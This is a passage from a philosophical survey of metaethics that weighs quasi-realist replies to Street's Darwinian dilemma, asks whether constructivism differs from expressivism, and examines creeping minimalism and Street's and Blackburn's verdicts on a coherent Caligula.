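If all three are true, careful reflection generally leads to true moral beliefs, because it makes us respond to what makes those beliefs true. Marta, for example, underestimates how much foreigners suffer. If their suffering is what makes it wrong to ignore them, better information would make her aware of it, and her concern about suffering would then lead her to believe that ignoring them is wrong.

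The first step is a moral premise. Quasi-realists read it as a claim about how people ought to form their attitudes, for example in response to pain rather than hearsay. Sinclair and Chamberlain defend its use by comparing it with explanations of perception. We explain why people's beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true by describing the cells in their eyes, and we know about those cells through observation. They think that if we can use facts learned by observation to explain why observation works, we can also use moral claims to explain why moral reflection works.

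The second step could turn out to be false. Perhaps we miss things when we reflect impartially because people understand them only through experience, such as what it is like to be poor. The first step could also be false, if we learn that morality depends on features other than those we now suppose. Sinclair and Chamberlain regard this as an advantage, because a method of moral thinking shouldn't come with a guarantee. The possibility of error also helps answer Street's comparison with the man who counts six chairs, since someone who relies on these three steps risks finding out that they were wrong and he doesn't.

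Ines is harder to fit into the account, because she knows the facts and still doesn't respond with concern. We can say she fails at the third step, or that her reflection isn't impartial. But she can answer that concern for compatriots is the appropriate response, and that being impartial means treating compatriots equally. So "appropriate" and "impartial" add moral standards to the one in the first step. Sinclair and Chamberlain are entitled to use these standards, because they are answering a reliability challenge. Street wouldn't allow this in reply to the Darwinian dilemma, because she would ask where our sense of an appropriate response came from.

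They also claim an advantage over constructivists, who they say make one method of forming moral beliefs infallible by letting its results constitute the truth. This is a little unfair to Street, who accepts that even careful reflection may go wrong. But her view does imply that someone who correctly worked out everything that followed from their values would be right about their own reasons, and a quasi-realist can deny this.

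### What depends on what

All these replies assume that quasi-realists can say what moral truths do and don't depend on. Berker objects that the conditionals they use to assert or deny that wrongness depends on us don't express dependence. Suppose that cruelty is wrong both because it causes pain and because we disapprove of it, and that either reason is sufficient by itself. Then cruelty would still be wrong if we approved of it, because of the pain, yet its actual wrongness would depend partly on our disapproval. So someone who says that cruelty would be wrong whatever we felt hasn't yet ruled out dependence on our attitudes. Street could say that such a person means less than realists do.

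Berker's repair uses the fact that attitudes have bases. A man may disapprove of kicking dogs on the basis of his belief that it hurts them. According to the proposal, when he says that kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, he expresses his disapproval together with its basis. Someone who says that it is wrong because we disapprove of it expresses disapproval based on a belief about what people disapprove of. Blackburn can refuse to base his disapproval on that belief. The proposal fits his moral complaint better than the conditional did, since he was complaining about the basis of the disapproval.

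Berker thinks the repair fails for the other half of Socrates' question. Realists can say, "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." But on a standard expressivist view, believing that kicking dogs is wrong just is disapproving of it. The sentence then seems to mean that the speaker disapproves of kicking dogs because she disapproves of kicking dogs, which nobody would intend. Gibbard and Gideon Rosen suggested to Berker that we should mention the dog's pain instead. Berker answers that even if there is always something better to say, quasi-realists still have to explain what the sentence means.

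Sinclair and Chamberlain suggest that when people use a moral word to explain a belief, it picks out the non-moral feature on which the speaker thinks the moral verdict depends. If the speaker thinks that kicking dogs is wrong because of the pain, "I disapprove of it because it is wrong" amounts to "I disapprove of it because it causes pain." This reading avoids the circle, and an observer could check whether the explanation is true of the speaker. But it doesn't cover everyone. A new employee may trust a colleague who tells her that a common sales practice is wrong, and disapprove of it for that reason, before she has any idea what is wrong with it, so her word "wrong" has no particular feature to pick out.

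### A claim within morality or about it?

Sun doubts that mind-independence is a moral claim. He imagines a community that accepts it, as we do. A catastrophe then transforms its members' characters, and they change their moral views about everything. Sun thinks we would still expect them to say that thinking an act wrong doesn't make it wrong, as long as they took their new views seriously. But we wouldn't be surprised if they gave up the principle that it is wrong to kill innocent people. If mind-independence were one more moral view, he argues, we should expect them to be as likely to give it up as the others.

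He adds that realists can explain their opponents' mistake better than quasi-realists can. If the claim is about morality, it is easy to see why expressivists misread it, because their theory can't accommodate the moral facts the claim describes. If it is a moral claim, any theory of moral language is compatible with it, so realists have no motive to misread it. Yet many philosophers take it to be about morality, and people without philosophical training often object that expressivism makes morality depend on our minds. Sun thinks quasi-realists have to accuse all these people of confusing a claim about how to act or judge with a description, a mistake competent speakers seldom make.

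Neil Sinclair suggested in 2008 that accepting mind-independence is part of using moral concepts. Moral talk helps people coordinate their attitudes, which it couldn't do if each person treated their own reactions as settling every question. The transformed community would therefore keep accepting mind-independence as long as its members kept moralizing. Sun replies with a second version of the story, in which the catastrophe has changed people's moral dispositions but they haven't yet judged anything. We still expect them to be disposed to accept mind-independence, even though they aren't using moral concepts at the time.

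Sun's story is less damaging than it looks. If a judge changed her mind about every defendant she had ever tried, we would still expect her to think that nobody should convict on hearsay, because a standard for reaching verdicts can survive a change in all of them. The transformed community would probably also still think that people shouldn't settle moral questions by tossing a coin, which seems to be a claim about how we ought to judge. On the internal reading, mind-independence is a standard of the same kind. The second version of the story adds little, since people can keep a standard while they aren't applying it. Sun's other point is harder to answer. Many people who say that morality doesn't depend on us do seem to be describing morality, and not just telling each other what to consider when they judge.

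In a note, Sun also remarks that Street's challenge wouldn't arise if the internal reading were right. On that reading, quasi-realists say only that we shouldn't consult our own attitudes when we judge an act, which doesn't imply that the act contains something for our judgments to track. But quasi-realists also say that our carefully formed moral beliefs are generally true and that creatures with opposite attitudes would be wrong. Those two claims are enough to raise the question of why we are the ones who got it right, even if the act contains nothing for us to detect.

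### What the replies cost

Gibbard's reply requires quasi-realists to say that moral facts are independent of us but exempt from a test that other independent facts have to pass. They then capture only part of what realists say, and critics can ask whether the exemption has any purpose except to avoid Street's argument. Dreier's reply uses no moral premises, but it requires anyone who accepts it to deny any content to a question that thoughtful people ask about their own attitudes. This is a serious problem for quasi-realists because they promised to leave ordinary moral thought unchanged.

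Quasi-realists who adopt Golub's reply must accept that nothing further explains why our inherited tendencies are good ones. They also lose an advantage over realists because, as Golub acknowledges, realists who think moral facts have no causes or effects can give the same reply. Sinclair and Chamberlain's reply is the most informative, but it relies on moral premises that Ines or Caligula would reject. Quasi-realists who use it also need an account of what it means for wrongness to depend on pain, and Berker's is incomplete.

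Blackburn's refusal to allow an external reading creates another problem. He must either tell people who think they are describing morality that they are making a moral claim, or admit that he means less than they do. Street's argument therefore leaves quasi-realists about where it leaves realists. Both can explain why we are right about cruelty, but only to someone who already grants that cruelty is wrong. Quasi-realists have not lost the argument, but expressivism once seemed to let them avoid it altogether. They could still avoid it by giving up mind-independence, as Street advises, but they would then have to accept that what is right varies with what people care about.

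## Whether constructivism is a position distinct from expressivism

An expressivist who took Street's advice and gave up mind-independence would agree with her about a great deal. Both would say that reasons arise from creatures caring about things, and that creatures who care about different things have different reasons. Several philosophers have concluded that constructivism isn't a separate theory, and that spelling it out leads to expressivism or some other familiar position.

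### Judging that something is a reason

Street's case for a separate theory begins with the claim that the two theories explain different things. Expressivists explain what people are doing when they call something a reason, while Street explains what the truth of such a claim "consists in", a phrase from Street's 2010 paper that Southwood quotes in *Constructivism About Reasons*. When Marta comes to say that she has a reason to donate abroad, an expressivist describes the attitude she is voicing, whereas Street says she is right because the claim follows from her other values and the facts.

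In Street's account, judging that something is a reason is a basic state of mind. We know it from experience, as when a child's crying seems to call for a response, and we can describe what it commits a person to, but we can't define it in other terms. Street denies that it is an ordinary belief, because it is necessarily connected to motivation and ordinary beliefs aren't. She also denies that it is a desire, because desiring something doesn't commit a person to the means necessary to get it.

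Expressivists, like Humean constructivists, start from a practical state of mind and use it to explain talk about reasons without adding anything mysterious to nature. Lenman, himself an expressivist, thinks Street has to say more about the state she calls basic.

Nadeem Hussain and Nishi Shah make a similar demand of Korsgaard. In their view, metaethics should explain what it is to think a normative thought, not which normative thoughts to accept. In *Metaethics and Its Discontents* (2012), they argue that Korsgaard's main claims don't conflict with realism or expressivism, because realists and expressivists could both accept the claims and give their own accounts of what they mean. Even if Korsgaard is right that we must value our humanity, for example, we can still ask whether valuing it means believing something about it or having an attitude more like love. Hussain and Shah grant that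 anyone who makes moral judgments presupposes that such judgments aren't all false, but this is no more a metaethical theory than believing that there are stars is a view in astronomy.

Street seems less open to this complaint, because she offers an account of what normative truth is. Some critics reply that constructivists who disagree about which procedure determines our reasons are only having a moral argument, which realists and expressivists could have too. Southwood answers with an example from cricket. One person thinks a batsman is out when the umpire gives him out, and another thinks he is out when the bowler's appeal is louder than 100 decibels. They may be disagreeing about what being out is, and constructivists may likewise be disagreeing about what a reason is. This is a good defense of Street's question, but she still has to explain the state of mind her answer relies on.

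### A forced choice

Lenman asks whether judging something to be a reason is a belief, a desire or something else, and Michael Ridge raises a similar question in the same 2012 volume. If the judgment is a belief, it must be about something.

A normative judgment might be the belief that a fact has a special normative property unlike anything in nature. Street briefly considers this and recognizes that, since she thinks there are no such properties, all the judgments her theory starts from would be false. Ridge doubts that she could confine the error to these starting points, and Lenman agrees that nobody can build anything sound from false judgments. Dale Dorsey tries to avoid the problem by separating what a normative judgment means from what makes it true, so that a judgment could be true because it coheres with others, even if nothing real corresponds to it. Lenman finds it puzzling why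 we should care about truth of that kind, since a set of horoscopes can be consistent without giving anyone a reason to act on them.

The belief might instead be that the judgment withstands scrutiny. Ridge objects that this makes the account circular. Suppose that when Marta judges that suffering is a reason to help, she believes only that this judgment survives testing against her other judgments. Her judgments about fairness and loyalty would likewise each be only the belief that it survives testing against the rest, and nothing would determine whether any of them does.

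Lenman also considers whether the starting points could be raw feelings, which become judgments only after testing. We might treat color this way, calling a thing red if its looking red survives checks on the lighting and the viewer's eyesight. Ridge doubts there is any pure feeling of normativity. He adds that feelings without content couldn't support or contradict one another, so there would be no web of judgments to which Street's test could apply.

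The remaining option is that the state is a practical attitude, like a desire or an intention. If only the starting judgments are attitudes, and our considered judgments are beliefs about which of them survive, Ridge thinks the result is a familiar form of subjectivism, on which people's reasons depend on what they want. If all judgments about reasons are attitudes, Lenman thinks the result is expressivism.

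### Desires and the means to satisfy them

Street's claim that desires don't bring a commitment to the means is supposed to block this last option. Finlay's account of desire in *Motivation to the Means* (2008) threatens that claim, although his opponents are rationalists such as Thomas Nagel and Korsgaard. They ask why someone who wants a soda is moved to put coins in a vending machine. We can apparently imagine a person who wants the soda, knows that the machine takes coins, and feels no inclination to insert any. Rationalists conclude that the desire can't supply the motive by itself, and that someone who is moved to insert coins must also recognize a requirement of reason.

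Finlay replies that we have misunderstood desire. On his analysis, to desire an end is to be motivated to bring it about, which means engaging in mental activity aimed at that end. Wanting the soda therefore includes some motivation to do whatever one believes will get it. Someone without that motivation wouldn't really want the soda, just as Street's traveler doesn't really judge that she must get to Rome.

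Even if Finlay is right, his link is weaker than Street's. It covers only what a person believes to be a means, whereas Street's also covers unnoticed means, such as the flight her traveler doesn't know she needs. Sankaran adds that desires can conflict without anyone failing at anything. A person can want both the United States and Mexico to win their soccer matches on the same day. But as Sankaran understands the role of a die-hard American fan, someone who doesn't wish failure on Mexico doesn't fully occupy it. Sankaran thinks judgments about reasons are more like this role than like wishes.

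Street can therefore probably maintain that judging something a reason is different from wanting it. But this doesn't separate her from expressivists, who, as Lenman points out, never said the two were the same. They think judgments about reasons are a special kind of desire, broadly understood, and the commitment to means may be part of what makes that kind special. Carla Bagnoli, a Kantian constructivist, makes the related point that expressivists need not start from desires at all. Gibbard's 1990 theory, for example, starts from the acceptance of norms.

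### Lenman's combined theory

Lenman keeps Street's test but uses it to explain a state of mind instead of a fact. He proposes that to think a consideration C is a reason for someone to φ is to favor letting C guide deliberation and action, so as to serve the concerns it bears on, because C and those concerns can withstand scrutiny in light of other reasons. If Marta thinks that suffering abroad is a reason to donate, she favors letting that suffering guide what she does, and she favors this because her concern about suffering holds up when she reflects on it.

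The test helps Lenman explain how such judgments differ from other desires. We have many conflicting desires, so we work out which ones we can endorse together. This requires some stability over time, since we have to rely on what we have already settled while we reconsider something else. Without it, Lenman thinks, we would have only a much simpler kind of practical thought, such as "Jimmy want fish, Jimmy grab fish".

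Lenman treats moral reasons similarly, but replaces the individual's scrutiny with a search for what we could all reasonably endorse. On this view, his intuition that torture is wrong is a deep unwillingness to accept any rules for his society that permit it. Anyone who wants to share a moral community with him has to deal with that unwillingness or persuade him to give it up.

Lenman concludes that each theory needs the other. Constructivists need expressivists to explain what judging and valuing are. Expressivists have to explain how people can justify moral claims without detecting moral facts, and constructivists can answer that people do so by seeking terms everyone could accept. But Lenman regards this answer as a moral view. Someone could propose instead that everybody defer to his own superior wisdom, by force if necessary. Lenman thinks we have excellent moral reasons to refuse,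 but expressivism itself doesn't supply them.

The combination is a good theory, but it changes Street's view rather than completing it. On Lenman's account, to think that Caligula has a reason to torture people is to favor letting the prospect of their pain guide him. We can accept that Caligula's values are coherent and still not favor this. Someone might favor everyone acting on their own coherent values, including Caligula, but that would be an unusual moral attitude. For Street, by contrast, the conclusion that Caligula has this reason follows from what reasons are.

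In *How Not to Be a Normative Irrealist*, Kalderon (2004) replies to Lenman's earlier suggestion that expressivists could adopt much of Scanlon's theory. He doubts that attitudes can correct one another. In one example, Edgar accepts a general norm that he should feel guilty when he disappoints people. Bernice expects him to take the blame for something she did, but he also accepts a norm against feeling guilty about refusing. He could remove the conflict by giving up either norm. Kalderon argues that the conflict explains why Edgar might change one of his attitudes, but not why the change would be a correction. If domineering parents had drilled the general norm into him and he saw no reason to act on it, giving in to Bernice would make him more consistent without correcting anything.

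An expressivist can answer that calling a change a correction means endorsing it, as Blackburn does when he distinguishes real from apparent improvements. But then consistency doesn't give an attitude its authority, and we have to decide which consistent outcomes to approve of. Street's rule that deeper values prevail has a similar problem.

### Street as a reductive realist

Ridge thinks the best interpretation of Street leads away from expressivism. On his reading, Street uses "normative judgment" in two senses. Primitive judgments are desire-like states, while the judgments that result from construction are beliefs about which primitive judgments would survive scrutiny. A person's reasons then depend on what they would want if a certain subset of their desires were more coherent. Ridge calls this a "sophisticated subjectivism", and it reduces facts about reasons to facts about psychology.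 Sankaran sets out this reading in order to reject it.

Philosophers who call such a view realist mean that it allows for real facts about reasons that people can state and believe. Schwartz and Velasco list Hussain and Shah among those who class constructivism as realist, though it isn't realist by Street's definition. Others classify the theory similarly but use different labels. Guardo takes for granted that it is subjectivist, and Greif thinks it is a kind of relativism and not a novel position.

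Sankaran objects that Street never divides judgments into two kinds. On Street's view, any judgment can be part of the standard for testing another, and can itself be tested later. Street also denies that the idea of one thing counting in favor of another can be reduced to non-normative terms. Sankaran therefore thinks that Ridge has replaced Street's theory about how judgments support one another with a theory about desires, and then criticized it for lacking what he removed.

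Sankaran is right that Street doesn't treat some judgments as permanently basic. The point about reduction is less decisive. Water is H2O, though nobody can discover that just by thinking about the word "water". Similarly, facts about reasons might be facts about people's minds even if we have no non-normative definition of "reason". Lenman quotes Street as saying that her theory "reduces facts about reasons to facts about what we judge" to be reasons. Since Street thinks that judging is a natural state of mind, that sounds like a reduction of the facts.

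### Leaving meaning to other people

Sankaran tries to avoid both expressivism and reduction by adding a theory of meaning. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to pet her dog. Her judgment commits her to some things and rules out others, such as ignoring the dog. If she alone determined what the judgment committed her to, she could never be wrong about those commitments. If facts independent of everyone's judgments determined them, Street would have to accept normative truths that did not come from any standpoint.

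Following Robert Brandom, Sankaran gives other people some of this authority. When the woman makes her judgment, she takes on a commitment, and the people she talks to keep track of what it involves. If they think she has acted against it, they can object, and the argument that follows helps settle what her words meant. Sankaran's larger example is slaveholders, who were already committed to more than they acknowledged. Some abolitionists argued that the slaveholders' own Christianity ruled out slavery, especially once people gave up false beliefs about the abilities of Africans.

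On this account, someone who judges that something is a reason ascribes a commitment or an entitlement, so the judgment is neither a desire nor a belief about a mysterious property. The agent still decides which judgments to make, while the community helps settle what they mean. This would explain how Marta can be wrong about what her values imply. The account gives us no new argument against Caligula, since a community can correct his understanding of his commitments without giving him kinder ones.

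It is less clear that the account supports a separate theory. Sankaran doesn't think people are committed to whatever their community currently says, because whole communities make mistakes. Their real commitments are the ones others ought to ascribe to them, and this "ought" needs an explanation too. A realist could offer one, and an expressivist could say that ascribing a commitment to someone is itself a practical attitude.

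### Constructivism all the way down

Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, argues that trouble of this kind is hard to avoid. He calls a constructivist theory ambitious if it is supposed to be a new kind of metaethical theory, or to show that the questions behind the old ones are confused. He states the general form of such theories roughly as follows, where P is any claim about practical reasons:

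For P to be the case is just for it to be true that subjects S would reach outcome O(P) if they followed procedure R in conditions C.

If we can describe the right-hand side without normative words, we have reduced normative facts to natural ones, as naturalists already did. If we need normative words such as "reasonable", we have to explain them, and a realist or expressivist explanation would make the whole theory realist or expressivist. An ambitious constructivist must therefore give a constructivist explanation of the right-hand side too, then of the claim that explains it, and so on without end.

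To see the problem, we can apply Hussain's argument to Ines and compare two series of claims:

- P: Ines has a reason to donate abroad. P₁: S would reach O(P). P₂: S would reach O(P₁), and so on.
- N: Ines has no reason to donate abroad. N₁: S would reach O(N). N₂: S would reach O(N₁), and so on.

P and N can't both be true. But on this theory P holds only because P₁ does, P₁ only because P₂ does, and so on, and the same goes for N. The two series have the same structure, so nothing could make one of them hold rather than the other. Either Ines would both have a reason and lack one from every standpoint, or there would be no answer at all. This differs from relativism, on which she might have a reason from one standpoint and not from another.

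Hussain adapts this argument from one that Bertrand Russell used against the theory that truth is coherence. Russell observed that "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" could fit into a consistent set of false claims, as it might in a novel. Defenders of the theory reply that a true claim has to cohere with what people actually believe. But this reply requires it to be a plain fact that people believe certain things, not just another claim that coheres with others.

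Hussain doesn't present this as a proof that ambitious constructivism is impossible, and it seems to threaten Sankaran's version more than Street's. Sankaran explains commitments by what people ought to ascribe to one another, so each step introduces another normative claim. For Street, what follows from a standpoint isn't a normative question, so her explanation can stop at non-normative facts about what Ines values and what follows from it. But a theory that stops there isn't ambitious in Hussain's sense, which returns us to something like Ridge's reading.

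### Standards of correct reasoning

Southwood thinks constructivism is poorly defined in this debate. Street defines it in terms of what follows from a standpoint according to rules that are part of valuing itself. This definition excludes David Gauthier, who derives morality from the desires of many separate individuals, and probably Rawls and Scanlon, who don't get their rules from the nature of valuing. It also comes close to including ordinary theories that base reasons on desires.

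Southwood proposes that constructivists are those who explain reasons in terms of correct reasoning. They hold that we have the reasons we do because of the standards that make reasoning correct, whereas we usually suppose that to reason correctly is to respond to reasons that are already there. Rawls's original position, for instance, vividly presents correct reasoning from liberal democratic premises.

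This definition covers more of the theories that people call constructivist, but Southwood admits that it leads back to the same choice. Constructivism is a form of naturalism if the standards of correct reasoning are social conventions, of non-naturalism if they are irreducible requirements, and of expressivism if talk of correctness expresses attitudes. Street would answer that the standards are part of what it is to value something. Southwood doubts this, because we can easily imagine people who break a valid rule of reasoning and still have the attitudes it governs.

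He suggests instead that the standards might be truths about "the thing to do", meaning the answer to the question we try to settle in practical reasoning. He calls this "a very big 'if'". Even if it works, expressivists may be able to accept it too. Gibbard could accept that we learn the thing to do by reasoning correctly, and then explain this claim, like other judgments about what one ought to do, as talk about plans.

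### What an expressivist must refuse

An expressivist could agree with Street that people have reason to do whatever follows from their own values. In agreeing, she would be expressing approval of letting people's values guide them, and on a minimalist view she could call the principle true. But she cannot add that the truth of a claim about Ines's reasons consists in its following from Ines's standpoint. If it did, a psychologist who knew the relevant facts could find out whether Ines has a reason to donate without taking any practical attitude. Expressivists think nobody can judge that Ines has a reason without taking such an attitude.

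Street needs the added claim to make her theory distinct from expressivism, but Sankaran reports an objection from Dreier that puts that claim in doubt. Dreier argues that, on Street's theory, reasons depend on an agent's judgments normatively rather than constitutively, because Street allows that people can be wrong about what their judgments commit them to. If this were right, an expressivist could accept the dependence as one more normative claim.

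But Street can allow for error without giving up the constitutive claim, because people's reasons can consist in what follows from their judgments and the facts, even if they haven't noticed everything that follows. She would then hold a view that expressivists have to reject. Her view would be much closer to the subjectivism that Ridge finds in her work, differing mainly in its claim that judging something to be a reason isn't a kind of desire.

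## Whether the two verdicts on alien evaluators differ once truth is taken minimally

Street says that the coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, and Blackburn says that Caligula's values are mistaken. These verdicts seem opposed, but they may differ only in wording. Blackburn uses "mistaken" and "true" in a minimal sense, so calling his verdict true adds nothing to condemning Caligula, and Street condemns Caligula too.

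### How minimalism spreads

James Dreier named the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. It begins with an expressivist who says "Torture is wrong" to voice disapproval and wants to go on talking as other people do. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, lists the principles that allow her to. Applied to her sentence, they are:

- "Torture is wrong" is true if and only if torture is wrong.
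- "Torture is wrong" expresses a belief if and only if it is the kind of sentence that can be true.
- Torture has the property of being wrong if and only if "Torture is wrong" is true.
- "Torture is wrong" represents torture as wrong if and only if it is true on the condition that torture is wrong.

Minimalists add that there is nothing more to truth, belief, properties or representation than such principles cover. An expressivist who says that torture is wrong can then call her sentence true. Because the sentence can be true, it expresses a belief, and because it is true, it is a fact that torture has the property of being wrong. She now accepts every sentence that realists use to state their view, without changing her account of what she was doing when she first said that torture is wrong.

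Blackburn has come to accept much of the moral realist's language. In 2015 he responded to the three theses by which Richard Boyd defined moral realism with "I agree to all these claims" (quoted in Simpson 2017, *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*). Akhlaghi notes that Blackburn still made an exception for "represents" in 2006, as he had in the interview with Dall'Agnol, but his recent work suggests that he would now drop that exception.

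A realist may want to distinguish two senses of each word, a thin one for expressivists and a heavier one for realists. Most quasi-realists can't accept this, because they deny that the heavier sense is intelligible. Akhlaghi thinks philosophers have conflated two problems. The first is how to distinguish the theories if minimalism is correct, which realists can dismiss by rejecting minimalism. The second is how to distinguish them when one side has adopted minimalism and the other hasn't. Anyone who wants to understand the debate faces this second problem, and Akhlaghi argues that no solution will satisfy both sides. Even if Akhlaghi is right, a distinction can be accurate when one side rejects the terms used to draw it.

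### What explains a moral belief

Dreier's own solution, which doesn't need a second sense of "true", is to ask each side to complete a sentence such as "Judith's believing that knowledge is intrinsically good consists in nothing more than …". A realist will mention goodness and how Judith's mind is related to it, while an expressivist will mention only attitudes, such as Judith's valuing knowledge for its own sake. The expressivist may agree that it is a fact that knowledge is good, but she doesn't use this fact to explain what Judith's belief is.

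Matthew Chrisman objected in 2008 that realists can't explain false beliefs in this way. Suppose Suzy believes that a certain act of torture is permissible, and it isn't. Her belief can't be related to the fact that the act is permissible, because there is no such fact. Simpson answers that realists can mention the property of being permissible instead, but he doesn't think the distinction should depend on properties either. The astronomer Le Verrier's beliefs about Vulcan represented the world as containing that planet, even though it doesn't exist. Error theorists similarly hold that moral thoughts represent the world but that nothing in the world matches them. Simpson therefore proposes that expressivists are those who leave representation, and anything it might reduce to, out of their explanation of moral thought and language.

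This is a better definition of expressivism, but it separates expressivists from everyone who thinks that moral thought is basically representational, not just from realists. Dreier has since become less attached to any single way of distinguishing expressivists from realists. In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), he suggests that different ways suit different purposes.

Dreier's sentence doesn't distinguish Street from Blackburn, because both would complete it by describing a practical state of mind, without mentioning any facts about reasons. They disagree about another sentence, "Caligula's having a reason to torture people consists in nothing more than …". Street can complete it by mentioning Caligula's values and the facts. Blackburn would reject the sentence on moral grounds, because he doesn't think that Caligula's enjoyment counts in favor of torturing anyone.

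### Do the verdicts contradict each other?

Minimalism about truth can't remove a contradiction. If one person says it is raining and another says it isn't, they still contradict each other when both add "and that's true". So we can leave out the word "true" and compare the verdicts themselves.

"Caligula's values are mistaken" and "Caligula has reason to torture people" don't contradict each other as they stand. We can think a counterfeiter's aims are bad and agree that he has reason to buy better ink. If "reason" means only that an act would serve the agent's aims, Blackburn can accept Street's sentence about torture. But Blackburn can also assert "Caligula has a reason to stop", which Street must deny. Both use "reason" here for something that counts in favor of an act, so it seems they can't both be right.

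Neither Blackburn nor Street can easily accept a reconciliation on which they are answering different questions, his about what is wrong and hers about what reasons this agent has. Street thinks the question of what is wrong is itself a question about reasons. Blackburn thinks that calling something a reason is already giving a verdict. He can allow a neutral inquiry into which acts would serve Caligula's aims, but he would say that its results don't establish what Caligula has reason to do.

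Taking truth minimally doesn't entitle Street to say "Caligula's values are mistaken", even in a thin sense. Minimalism only lets someone who is already entitled to say this add that it is true. Expressivists are entitled to say it because, on their account, the sentence expresses their rejection of his values, but Street holds that values are mistaken only if they fail scrutiny from the person's own standpoint, and Caligula's don't.

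Street could also call Caligula's values mistaken or evil by adopting an expressivist account of those words while keeping her own account of "reason". She could then say, and call it true, that his values are evil and that he has every reason to act on them. Schwartz and Velasco observe that constructivists often neglect traditional questions about moral language, which leaves room for this addition. The resulting view is coherent, but it gives up Street's assumption that all of ethics is about reasons. She would also have to explain why "reason" doesn't express an attitude if "evil" does. Blackburn would say that it does, and that she no longer needs a separate account of "reason".

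### Copying the quasi-realist

Expressivists may not be the only ones who can talk like realists. Streumer argues that if the quasi-realist's moves work, reductive realists can make them too. These realists think that every normative property is one that we could also ascribe in descriptive words. Critics often accuse them of relativism, and Streumer starts with the version that seems most open to the charge. On this version, "is wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever uses the words. Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, so he seems to speak truly when he says that lying is wrong, and she seems to speak truly when she says that it isn't. This appears to conflict with three things that people tend to think:

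1. We can be mistaken about whether something is wrong.
2. If one person thinks that an act is wrong and another thinks that it is right, at least one of them is mistaken.
3. If we hadn't thought that a wrong act was wrong, it would still have been wrong.

Quasi-realists say these claims express further attitudes. The first expresses approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval after learning something new. The second expresses disapproval of people responding in opposite ways to the same facts. The third expresses disapproval of doing the act even in circumstances where we don't disapprove of it.

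Streumer's reductive realist agrees that people have these attitudes but uses them to define properties. When Fred says that lying would have been wrong even if we hadn't thought so, he means, roughly, that lying has the property of being something he disapproves of, even as done in circumstances where he wouldn't disapprove of it. If Fred has this attitude, his claim is true. The realist can call the claim true without minimalism, because it expresses a belief that ascribes a property. He also avoids most of Geach's problem about "if", since on his view moral sentences work like other descriptive sentences.

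It still seems that Fred and Susan are both right about lying. Streumer responds by revising the view so that "is wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever assesses whether the judgment is true. When Fred assesses the two judgments, his is true and Susan's is false, and the reverse holds when Susan assesses them. Nobody can call both judgments true without having incompatible attitudes to lying, which is also what quasi-realists say.

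To test whether any important difference remains, Streumer imagines two communities that are exactly alike, down to their members' attitudes and the sentences they accept, except that quasi-realism is true of one and the reductive theory of the other. Suppose you live in one of them and try to find out which by asking people whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it. In both communities, everyone says no, lying is wrong because it undermines trust. Where the reductive theory is true, the wrongness of lying consists in their disapproval, so their disapproval isn't one of the facts that make lying wrong.

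You could try to measure how strongly each community's moral judgments motivate its members. In the first community, to think that lying is wrong is to disapprove of it, while in the second it is to believe that one disapproves, which seems less closely connected to action. But quasi-realists already allow that people sometimes aren't moved by their moral judgments, so the difference would probably be too small to notice. Asking the communities' own philosophers wouldn't help, because they would be as divided as ours.

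Streumer calls both theories versions of "perspectivalism". On this view, two conflicting moral judgments can't both be true from any one person's perspective, but each may be true from the perspective of the person who made it. More robust realists deny the second claim. Streumer suggests that the important question may be whether perspectivalism is true, and that we could leave the choice between its versions to linguistics. He also admits that robust realists may instead suspect that something is wrong with these moves if they can make even a plainly relativist theory sound realist.

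### Could a constructivist copy these moves?

In a note, Streumer sets aside Street's theory, which he classes as agent relativism, the view that the truth of a judgment depends on the standards of the person it is about. This view differs greatly from his own starting point, because Street can already accept all three claims when they concern what other people think about Caligula's reasons. We can be mistaken about whether Caligula has a reason to torture people, because we may have misunderstood what he values. If we say that he has one and his sister denies it, one of us is wrong. And if he does have one, he has it whatever we or she think.

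Here Street is closer to the robust realist than to Blackburn. Her theory isn't a version of perspectivalism, because assessing the sister's judgment from the sister's own perspective doesn't make it true. But Street can't say that he would have a reason to stop no matter what he valued.

A constructivist could copy Streumer's move to get this claim too. She would say that the claim ascribes to Caligula's torturing the property of being disapproved of by whoever assesses the claim, even when the torturer values it. We do disapprove of it, so we could call the claim true. But the assessor's attitudes would then determine what reasons Caligula has, so she would no longer hold Street's theory.

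She could instead apply the move to "wrong" but not to "reason". This would produce the same divided theory as borrowing from expressivists, with Streumer's account of properties in place of their account of attitudes. She could then say that Caligula acts wrongly and would do so whatever he valued, but not that this gives him any reason to stop.

We can add a third community to Streumer's two, in which people use "reason" exactly as Street's theory says. We could identify it by describing the coherent Caligula and asking whether he has a reason to stop. People in the first two communities who share our attitudes would say yes, while people in the third would say no. So even if Streumer is right that the difference between his two theories is unimportant, the same isn't true of the difference between Street and Blackburn, who disagree about which sentences to accept.

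### Communities that mean different things by "good"

Street's 2006 paper considers a realist who holds that a community's attitudes determine what its word "good" refers to. Suppose our attitudes make the word refer to one natural property, such as relieving suffering, and the attitudes of a nation of Caligulas make it refer to another, such as spreading suffering. The realist adds that our word keeps its reference when we talk about imagined situations, so we can truly say that relieving suffering would be good even if we had all come to value the opposite. Street denies that this is genuine realism. When the two communities seem to disagree, she says, they are "simply talking past each other", and no standard independent of their attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better.

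Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, agrees that the communities don't disagree but denies that this makes value depend on minds. If we had used the numeral "2" to mean three, "E = mc²" would have been false. But what we actually mean by it would still have been true, so the possibility of using the numeral differently doesn't make physics depend on us.

Williamson also uses the Twin Earth example to argue that "Parochialism does not entail relativism." On the planet Twin Earth, the clear liquid that people drink and call "water" is a compound called XYZ rather than H2O. Their sentence "Water is XYZ" and our sentence "Water is H2O" are both true. The two communities mean different things by "water", but neither is wrong about chemistry, and the chemical facts don't depend on anyone's opinion. Likewise, a leopard's catching an impala is good for the leopard and bad for the impala,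 and these are ordinary facts about what each animal needs.

This is a sound objection to Street's definition, which requires only that some evaluative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes. But it gives us little to say against the nation of Caligulas. If their "good" refers to spreading suffering, they speak truly when they call torture good, and we speak truly when we say it isn't. Williamson thinks people may be able to reason from such local values to more universal ones, as physicists did with their picture of matter, but says it is an open question how far they can go. Until they reach those more universal values, his realist is no better placed than Street to tell Caligula that he is mistaken.

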